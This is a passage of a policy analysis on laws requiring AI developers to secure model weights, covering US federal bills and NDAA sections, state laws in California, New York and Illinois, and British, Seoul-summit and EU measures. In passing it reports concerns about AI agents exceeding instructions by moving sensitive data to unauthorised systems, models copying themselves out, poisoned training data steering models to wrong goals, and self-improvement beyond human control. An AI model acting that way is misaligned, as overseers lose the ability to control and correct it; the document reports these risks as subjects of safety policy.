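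The committee approved the intelligence bill by unanimous consent on 10 September 2025. At the same meeting it rejected seven amendments, each by 14 votes to 12 with every Republican opposed (House Intelligence Committee, 2025). Evidently neither party considered the playbook important enough to hold up the larger bill, but the vote doesn't show how many members actively wanted it.

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced their companion bill, S. 3202, on 19 November. Its text, in AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), replaced the playbook with "security guidance" and left out both the question about security levels and the study of government-built AI. The Senate bill was stronger in other respects, adding coverage of sabotage and the AI supply chain and specifically requiring advice on protecting weights,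 vetting staff and countering espionage. The NSA would also have had to prepare classified material for briefing service providers.

The publicity did not reflect the change. In *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, Sen. Mark Kelly's office still promised "contingency plans" for advanced AI, although the Senate text did not mention them. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* also reported that the NSA would prepare backup plans.

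Neither bill passed on its own. Congress instead put a shorter provision, section 6601, into the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the yearly defence law, which took effect on 18 December. The table compares the original House bill with section 6601 as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025).

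| Subject | H.R. 3919 | Section 6601 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive strategies | NSA must develop them | NSA must develop them | Survived |
| Technology covered | AI whose theft would gravely threaten national security | "Advanced" AI, which the section does not define | Vaguer |
| Type of attack | Theft, defined to include weights and algorithmic insights | Theft and sabotage, without a definition of either | Wider but vaguer |
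| Attackers | States and other well-resourced groups | States only | Narrower |
| Contact with developers | NSA must consult them and visit AI facilities | NSA "may" collaborate with companies that volunteer | Softened |
| Deadlines | Reports to Congress after 90 and 270 days | None | Vanished |
| Publication | A public version | NSA must publish, but may do so at a classified level | Softened |
| Government-built AI | Analysis of a hypothetical project | None | Vanished |

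Section 6601 is closer to the Senate bill than to the House one. Like the Senate bill, it covers sabotage, uses nearly the same phrase about the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of AI systems, and lacks the study of government-built AI. But it also lacks the Senate bill's deadlines, required contact with developers and public report, so those omissions do not come from the Senate bill.

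The negotiators gave no public explanation. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* discusses neighbouring provisions on AI but not section 6601. There is no direct evidence that the White House objected to the study, though it would have fit poorly with the Action Plan, which gave companies the leading role in AI development.

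The missing deadlines may matter more in practice than the missing study. If the House bill's timetable had applied from the day the defence law took effect, the NSA would have had to send Congress a final report by 14 September 2026. Section 6601 sets no deadline, so Congress has no fixed date on which to ask about delays.

Section 6601 orders the NSA to produce official guidance, which is the third step on the five-step measure. Developers may ignore that guidance. The agency was already writing such advice without a specific order. FedScoop noted that it had published guidance on deploying AI systems securely and on protecting the data used to train and run them. Section 6601 added a legal duty to address theft by foreign states.

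### Security through Pentagon contracts

Two other sections of the defence law deal with the Pentagon's own AI. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for the AI it uses (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must address tampering, leaked data, attempts to extract a model and attacks through suppliers. The department also had to review its existing practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026. These duties fall on the Pentagon, so they would affect a developer only indirectly, as a supplier.

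Section 1513 affects companies more directly. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must write a framework of cyber and physical security practices for the AI it acquires. It must then change its purchasing rules, or take similar action, to require contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department to follow those practices. Matheny had proposed much the same thing to senators in April 2023.

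The strictest rules apply to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to attract skilled attackers. Contractors must give these systems protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for purposes such as intelligence and military command. Section 1513 does not mention RAND's levels, but its rules must be proportionate to the harm that would follow if someone stole or tampered with the technology, which is close to RAND's reasoning.

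Section 1513 could also close a gap in the Action Plan, which aimed to protect the military's data centres but not the developer's own copy of the same model. The law covers a system the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components" in its development and deployment, including weights, source code, training data and the methods used to create the model. If a company sells the Pentagon a chatbot and keeps the weights on its own servers, the Pentagon could now require the company to guard those servers as well, and perhaps the research behind the chatbot.

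How far the rules reach will depend on how the Pentagon writes them. The law directs officials to tailor them narrowly and to weigh the downsides of slowing AI development. It is also unclear whether paying for access to a model counts as acquiring it. If it does not, a developer could serve the military over the internet without the rules covering its weights. Insider threats are another weak point. The framework must address risks from the Pentagon's workforce, but the law does not specifically mention contractors' employees.

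Even broad rules would probably not cover a developer's newest internal model, which thieves may want most, because the developer has not sold it to anyone. They would probably also not cover a company that doesn't sell to the Pentagon, whether by its own choice or because the department refuses to buy. The Pentagon's decision to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk shows that such a refusal is realistic. If the department shuts out a leading developer, it also loses this way of improving that developer's security.

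The rules would be an enforceable security requirement, the fifth step, for companies that accept the contracts. The law set no deadline for the Pentagon to finish them, but it required the department to update the defence committees on its progress within 180 days. Neither that update nor the report under section 1512 has to be public, so outsiders may not learn for some time whether the department is on schedule.

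### How two advocacy groups read the law

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, welcomed the defence bill on 12 December 2025, after the House passed it. Apollo's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) discusses sections 1512, 1513 and 6601 among others, but mostly as ways to stop AI from acting against its users' intentions. Apollo warned, for example, that an attacker could poison a military model's training data so that the model later pursued the wrong goals.

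That is a fair reading of sections 1512 and 1513, which both cover tampering, but it reads too much into section 6601. Apollo linked that section to the principle that people should be able to switch off a misbehaving model, although the required guidance concerns theft and sabotage by foreign states. The closest support is a phrase allowing the NSA to work with others on "model safety and security". Apollo called its reading preliminary. It also had a professional interest in the provisions on testing, because it evaluates models for misbehaviour.

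Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a list of five "wins worth celebrating" in the law. One was section 1513, which ARI said it had "directly advocated for". ARI argued that the section's purchasing rules would give suppliers a commercial reason to build in protection against model theft and poisoned data. The list did not include section 6601, although ARI had endorsed the bill it came from. Because the list covered AI policy generally, the omission does not prove that ARI was disappointed with section 6601. But ARI would have had reason to prefer section 1513, because its rules bind contractors and section 6601 offers only advice.

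ARI's statement shows that it asked for section 1513, but not that Congress acted because ARI asked. RAND, IFP and Anthropic had also proposed using federal contracts or purchasing to improve security.

### What the NSA had published by December 2026

Almost a year after section 6601 became law, the NSA does not appear to have published any guidance on protecting model weights from theft, though it has issued three documents on related subjects.

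In March 2026 the NSA and its allies published guidance on the AI supply chain, meaning the data, models, software, hardware and outside services that go into an AI system. The guidance covers dangers such as poisoned data, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. It advises organisations to identify their suppliers, ask about their security and obtain an inventory of each system's components, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. The guidance overlaps with section 6601, which also covers supply chains, but it mainly helps organisations check what they buy. Developers also need to know how to stop spies from stealing the systems they build.

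A September advisory on distillation came closest to addressing theft. NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. They advised developers to watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter answers to suspected copiers and share information with one another. H.R. 3919 would probably have counted this copying as theft, but distillation leaves the weights on the developer's servers, so it requires different defences from weight theft. The agencies said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the state ran the campaigns.

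In October the NSA joined NIST and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, so it would not apply to a spy hijacking an agent to steal weights. The advice could still help with one kind of insider threat, because NSA (2026) gave moving sensitive data to unauthorised systems as an example of what such agents might do.

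The NSA's AI Security Center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. Its web page includes theft in its definition of AI security but lists no guidance on theft. The centre's stated purpose is to promote secure AI in national security systems and among military suppliers, so a frontier developer without defence contracts is not its main audience.

The NSA may be doing more in private. On 8 December 2026 it told Axios that it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It made the statement to deny reports that it was slowing down technology, and did not mention any guidance. Section 6601 lets the agency share its advice at a classified level with companies it selects, so some developers may already have it.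 H.R. 3919 would have required a public version, which would have let everyone else check whether the advice exists.

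## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

A state law can bind every large developer that does business in the state, unlike the NSA's guidance or the Pentagon's contract rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to secure their models, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require large developers to describe how they protect model weights but let the developers decide how strong that protection should be.

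### The duty in SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its cybersecurity clause, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification before training began. The protections had to suit the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", which the bill defined as skilled, well-resourced attackers who combine hacking, physical methods and deception. That definition fits a foreign intelligence service, so a company that had prepared only for ordinary criminals would have struggled to comply.

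The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report any theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon.

California's attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to fix its security. If a violation caused injury, theft of property or an imminent threat to the public, the developer could also have faced a fine of up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and $60 million. On the five-step measure, this was an enforceable security requirement.

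The bill named no RAND security level, so how much security the clause required would have depended on the meaning of "reasonable". The bill made the quality of rivals' safety and security protocols relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care, so if all companies were at SL3, each could have cited the others in its defense. A state agency would have had to publish more specific guidance from 2027, which might have raised the standard over time.

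### The campaign and the veto

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it. Senator Scott Wiener's office named the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as the sponsors of SB 1047. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. The campaign's web page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* listed cybersecurity, safety testing and monitoring among the "basic precautions" that developers of very expensive models should take.

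Most of the public argument concerned the bill as a whole. The AI researcher Andrew Ng told KQED that it would have startups hiring lawyers, auditors and consultants "to guard against purely hypothetical risks". He also complained about legal ambiguity, which applies to the cybersecurity clause because a company could not have known in advance what a court would find reasonable. His concern for startups applies less well, since few of them spend $100 million on computing for one model. The theft of a valuable file is also less hypothetical than most of the dangers the bill addressed.

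Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Meta published the weights of its main models, but the clause covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would not have made Meta responsible for copies others had downloaded.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems can do.

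Newsom did not mention SB 1047's cybersecurity clause, and some of his objections apply to it better than others. His objection that the bill overlooked smaller models applies, because a small model that helps design pathogens would be worth stealing and the bill might not have covered it. His objection that the bill ignored where models are deployed applies less well, because a thief could use a stolen model in a different setting. Newsom also rejected the view that California should leave national security risks to the federal government, so the veto left room for a narrower state law.

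### The description in SB 53

Newsom appointed a working group of academics and policy experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener used some of its recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic supported the bill, which Wiener's office said turned the developers' voluntary commitments into law.

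*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, the seventh of which is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. The law defines "model weight" but not "unreleased". The word most naturally covers any weights that the developer has not published, including those behind a public chatbot, but a company could argue that it covers only the weights of models not yet on sale. The ten subjects do not include algorithmic insights.

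The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said in its September analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. SB 53 weakened other duties from SB 1047 in the same way. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, while a July 2025 draft of SB 53 required them only to disclose whether they could, which the committee called "a disclosure requirement only". The final law does not mention shutdown.

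Companies must describe how they secure model weights if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. The revenue threshold exempts small firms, but a well-funded startup with few customers could also have an equally dangerous model and publish nothing about its security.

The rule on reporting theft is weaker than the one in SB 1047. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, but only if the access "results in death or bodily injury". A spy agency that copies a model and uses it quietly may never cause an injury that anyone can trace to the theft. The committee listed the injury requirement among several changes that narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. Other changes removed independent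 audits, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

Staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents may report dangers to the attorney general or federal authorities. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and stem from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, so poorly secured weights could qualify. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, as the 2024 right-to-warn letter had requested.

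### What California could do about weak security

A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue keeps an unreleased model on its ordinary company network, where 400 researchers can copy the weights, and has no defence against a bribed employee. The developer discloses this in general terms in its framework, where it also states, accurately, that managers review the list of authorised staff once a year.

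Under SB 53, California's attorney general could not fine a company for weak security, or make it remove anyone's access to its model weights, if the company had published a truthful description of its security and followed its own framework. If a researcher sold the weights to a foreign government, the company would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt as a result. An employee could warn the attorney general that the company's security was dangerously weak, but the attorney general would still have no power under the law to make the company fix it.

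The state could act if the company skipped the yearly review, left weight security out of its framework or falsely claimed that only 40 people had access to the weights. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million, or 0.05 per cent of the company's revenue. Under SB 1047, by contrast, the attorney general could have argued in court that the company's protections against a foreign intelligence service were themselves unreasonable.

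SB 53 therefore reaches the fourth step, a duty to disclose, and goes slightly further because a company must keep the promises in its framework. A developer that promised to have two people approve every copy of the weights would break the law if it didn't do so. However, it could withdraw the promise by changing its framework and publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days. Because promises are binding while they are in the framework, a cautious company's lawyers have a reason to promise as little as possible.

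A real company would also be unlikely to publish such an unflattering account. SB 53 lets developers redact details to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets, as long as they explain what kind of information they removed and why. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full description of the defences would help a thief. But SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted document on request, whereas SB 53 only requires the company to keep it for five years.

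### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised it for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections as well as safety protocols. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that developers would have had 72 hours to report an unauthorised disclosure of model weights that increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. A legal summary republished on Mondaq as *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* also listed a yearly independent audit among the requirements.

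Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced the original text with one close to SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version has neither the audit nor whistleblower protections. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

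The weights clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the same as California's, except that developers must describe "in detail" how they protect model weights. Promising only "appropriate" protection might therefore not be enough. The act keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline, but developers now have to report a theft of weights only if it causes death or injury.

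New York's law may achieve more than California's because an experienced regulator will administer it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act from January 2027, and the department can write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The department could perhaps specify what a detailed description must contain, such as how many people can read the weights and what kind of attacker the defences should stop. A rule requiring a minimum level of protection would be harder to justify because the act requires only descriptions.

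### Audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, restored the audit requirement. From January 2028, large developers must publish a framework with the same clause on model weights as California's and hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with any necessary redactions.

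Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The audit addresses a weakness in those laws, because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer's framework is true just by reading it. If a developer said that only a few people could access its model weights, an auditor might find a way around the access controls like the one William Saunders described at OpenAI.

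But the audit tests whether companies comply with "their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so the imaginary developer with 400 authorised researchers would pass. The act also asks for auditors with expertise in the safety of frontier models, which is different from skill in stopping spies. Because auditors are another group of outsiders with access to sensitive information, the act lets developers ban copying and require auditors to work on site.

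The table compares the three states' laws with the stronger versions that came first.

| Law | Duty concerning weights | When a developer must report their theft | Independent audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Protect them reasonably, including against sophisticated attackers | Within 72 hours, if it raises the risk of critical harm | Yearly | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
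| SB 53 | Describe protection and follow the description | Within 15 days, if it causes death or injury | None | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, before amendment | Have reasonable cybersecurity protections | Within 72 hours, if it raises the risk of critical harm | Yearly | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, amended | Describe protection in detail and follow the description | Within 72 hours, if it causes death or injury | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
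| Illinois act | Describe protection and follow the description | Within 72 hours, if it causes death or injury | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

Of the three laws, only California's SB 53 applied to developers' frameworks in 2026. In it, the legislature acknowledged that the major companies already published frameworks but found them inconsistent. On weight security, for example, Google DeepMind's framework named a RAND level, while Anthropic's did not cover some insiders. SB 53 allows both approaches, so readers will still find it hard to compare companies. The state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, due from January 2027, will be anonymous and so will not identify a developer with poor security.

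### The federal attempt to override state laws

OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws like these in March 2025. President Trump later issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the administration. At the signing, Pritzker told the Daily Herald that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation".

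An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a federal rule with the necessary legal authority, or a court ruling. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A broad act of Congress could therefore override California's clause on model weights without mentioning security.

The usual complaint about state AI laws, that companies must follow a patchwork of different rules, has some merit for audits and reporting deadlines. It has very little for weight security, because one sufficiently detailed framework could satisfy all three states. A better argument for leaving weight security to the federal government is that it has intelligence about foreign attackers that states lack. That argument supports a stronger federal rule, but it doesn't justify removing state rules without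 replacing them.

All three states have prepared for a federal rule by allowing officials to accept equivalent federal requirements for reporting incidents. Illinois can also treat a developer that follows a suitable federal rule as complying with its whole act. The federal rule would have to include independent audits, but the act does not require it to cover weight security, so the state's weight security clause could unintentionally stop applying to that developer.

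Congress could instead copy SB 53 into federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed this because SB 53 would be hard to keep up to date, and wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce standards. Its objection is especially strong for lab security. A national version of SB 53 that also overrode state laws would still require developers to describe their security, but it would stop any state from returning to the duty in SB 1047. Losing that option could affect developers' actual defences more than losing the present clauses, which a company with weak security can already satisfy.

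## How Britain, the Seoul summit and the European Union responded

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately. It came into force in August 2024, a month before California's governor vetoed a similar requirement for frontier models, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU requirement since August 2026. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and has published detailed advice on securing model weights, but no British law requires developers to follow it. Companies made a similar but voluntary commitment to secure their models at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

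### Britain's advice before the first summit

In October 2023, days before the summit, the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a paper on good practice for frontier developers. Its chapter on "security controls including securing model weights" has eight groups of practices. Under these practices, developers should identify, track and protect their valuable assets, including weights and training data. They should hold suppliers to their own security standards and watch for signs of attack. To reduce the risk from insiders, they should make the board responsible for security, screen permanent, temporary and contract staff according to their roles, and monitor them throughout their careers.

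Some of the paper's most useful advice is outside that chapter. It warns that just possessing some models may be dangerous, because the developer may be unable to keep the weights from a bad actor. A developer might therefore need stronger security before its own staff use a model, not just before customers do. The paper recommends that outside evaluators test models through a controlled interface unless the developer can be sure a downloaded copy would not spread. It also recommends that companies report security incidents and near misses to the government, and says they may need to tell security agencies directly about their cyber defences. The White House pledge of July 2023 did not include such reporting.

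However, the paper does not specify which attackers a developer should be able to stop. It recommends a "suitable level of screening", for example, but each company can decide what is suitable. The UK government's announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, adds that the processes "do not represent government policy that must be enacted". The paper is official guidance, the third of the five steps. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies at the same time.

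### The AI Security Institute and the Manchester Compact

Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Despite the new name, the institute mostly studies the dangers that models pose to the public and does much less on the risk of model theft. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, it tests leading models before and after release and helps companies strengthen their safeguards. Those safeguards do little against a thief, who can remove them from a stolen copy. The institute is a research body inside a government department and has no legal power to order a developer to fix weak security.

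The UK government has shown more interest in weights as a research problem. Its call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, asked for ideas on preventing unauthorised copying of weights, checking that a computer is running only approved weights, and improving confidential computing. This work is useful because the SL5 Task Force found that some of the hardware needed for the highest security level does not exist yet. But developers would still decide whether to use the results. Britain also has a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity, explained in the government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, but it was written for AI systems in general.

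On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which he wants to conclude while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
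- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

None of the four mentions model weights or developers' security. The last could cover theft, and the independent checks could include a company's defences, but the announcement mentions neither. Burnham's main concern was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The AI Security Institute had briefed him on this danger, and The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

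There is still time to add lab security. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and a standard for independent checks would be an obvious place to include it. Including it would also help with the problem that worries Burnham, since a thief who copied a self-improving model could run it without any of the controls the compact is meant to guarantee.

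The closest Britain has to a binding rule is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government has promised to pass. It would tighten security rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A British data centre that holds a frontier model would therefore have to meet certain standards. But the bill is meant to keep services running, and a thief could copy a model's weights without disrupting any service.

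### The Seoul promise and what became of it

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to commitments that Britain and South Korea had arranged. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include a promise to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model ...". The wording is almost the same as in the White House pledge ten months earlier, so the governments had added signatories without strengthening the promise. A company that spent any money on protecting weights could claim to have kept it.

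The Seoul group's wider membership was still an achievement. The White House had signed up seven American companies, while Seoul also included Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Four more developers joined by February 2025.

Critics objected immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quoted Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop, who called the commitment "a classic case of empty promises" and complained that its principles were vague. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was more positive, telling Tech Monitor that the commitment was an important step but would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

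The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and outsiders can check that promise. METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated) that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by 2025 had published such policies. Every policy in METR's first comparison, in August 2024, committed the developer to protecting weights against more sophisticated thieves as its models became more dangerous.

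By METR's count, most signatories had written a policy and eight had not. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether any company's weights became harder to steal, because they had no right to inspect the companies' security. The promise also let each company choose its own level of protection, and those levels differ widely, as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's policies illustrate.

### The duty in the EU's AI Act

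The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order and California's law. Article 55 requires the developers of such models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

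"Adequate" is no clearer than "reasonable" in California's vetoed bill. To help clarify it, the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Developers may choose whether to sign the code, but a company that does not adhere to it has to demonstrate compliance with the law in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

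Developers have an incentive to sign the code because it makes dealing with the regulator easier. The European Commission said in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* that it would focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they kept to the code. Signatories therefore know what the Commission will check, while other developers have to persuade it that their own approach is good enough.

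### What the code requires

Commitment 6 of the final *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of which is hosted by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, and it must take account of how capable the company's models are and will become. Foreign intelligence services are not on the compulsory list, but a leading developer would find it hard to argue that it did not expect them.

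The code then lists measures for reaching the goal. The table gives the main ones.

| Danger | What signatories must do |
|---|---|
| Forgotten or unauthorised copies | Keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
| Theft from storage or in transit | Encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security and decrypt them only into temporary memory |
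| Theft while a model is running | Use confidential computing "as appropriate", and protect the software that reads the weights, for example by limiting how fast data can leave |
| Disloyal or compromised staff | Check the backgrounds of people who could reach the weights, limit their number, and review permissions at least every six months |
| Physical intrusion | Admit only necessary staff to data centres and inspect the sites regularly |
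| Sabotage, or a model copying itself out | Check training data for tampering and run models in isolated environments |
| Defences that don't work | Use test attacks, staff integrity tests and constant monitoring, with outside reviewers if the company lacks the expertise |

A company may replace many of these measures with others that achieve the same purpose, if it justifies the change. This flexibility avoids forcing companies to keep outdated defences, a common problem with security rules, but it makes the code harder to enforce because officials have to judge whether the alternative is as good. The code is also less exact than RAND's benchmarks, since it mentions rate limits without giving a number.

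The listed measures focus on model weights and do not explicitly cover algorithmic insights, although general protections such as background checks and secure networks would help protect those too.

Signatories can drop all these protections for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing the inferior model. But a model could qualify for the exemption soon after its release. The AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The code also does not explain how to compare two models when one is better overall and the other is better at something dangerous, such as designing pathogens.

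The imaginary developer with 400 authorised researchers could comply with California's law by describing its arrangements truthfully, but would find compliance much harder in Europe. Under the code it would have to name insiders among the attackers it defends against, limit access to the weights and give the EU's AI Office a full report on its defences. It would also have to report any theft of the weights within five days, even if nobody had been hurt. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. With revenue of $2 billion, this company could be fined up to $60 million, compared with $1 million for each violation in California.

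Developers must give the AI Office their reports without redactions, unless national security laws require redactions. If the US government were to classify details of how an American developer protects its model weights, European officials might not see those details.

### From a RAND level to a company's own goal

The experts wrote three drafts before the final code, and their approach to security became less specific towards the end. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, proposed numerical targets for much of the developers' safety work. It would also have required developers to include outside security reviews in their reports to the AI Office and to keep protecting a model after withdrawing it from sale. The final code keeps versions of both requirements, and developers must protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete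 them.

In March 2025 the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the numerical targets but set a minimum security level on RAND's scale. Developers would have had to meet the goal of SL3 or an equivalent and work towards higher levels. The final code has no such minimum. It mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a company can compare its defences with when it reports to the AI Office.

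The final code still names non-state attackers and insiders, the same groups that define SL3, so the change is smaller than it looks. But it omits RAND's indication of how many people and how much money those attackers might have. A signatory can now plan for weaker criminals and still claim to have covered non-state threats, although the AI Office could reject that claim.

RAND had warned against using the levels as a standard, which gave the drafters a respectable reason to remove the number. Developers also had a reason to want it removed. Google DeepMind, for example, had already argued against going above SL2 for several kinds of misuse. It is unclear whether such objections caused the change.

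### The drafters and their critics

Safety researchers had far more direct influence here than in any of the American cases. As chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups, Bengio, Samwald, Schaake and colleagues wrote the text itself, *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). Bengio, who had endorsed the 2024 right-to-warn letter, led the group on technical measures. His colleagues included Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up Britain's institute.

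The code's drafters could not decide its contents alone, because more than 1,000 people and organisations took part and the Commission had to approve the result. HackerOne, a company that pays outside hackers to find flaws in its clients' systems, said in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that it had pressed for test attacks and rewards for reporting flaws. Both are in the final list. HackerOne sells these services, so it had a commercial interest as well as relevant experience. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, backed the code more generally and compared it to safety standards for car engines. METR later turned the code into *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model policy that companies could adapt.

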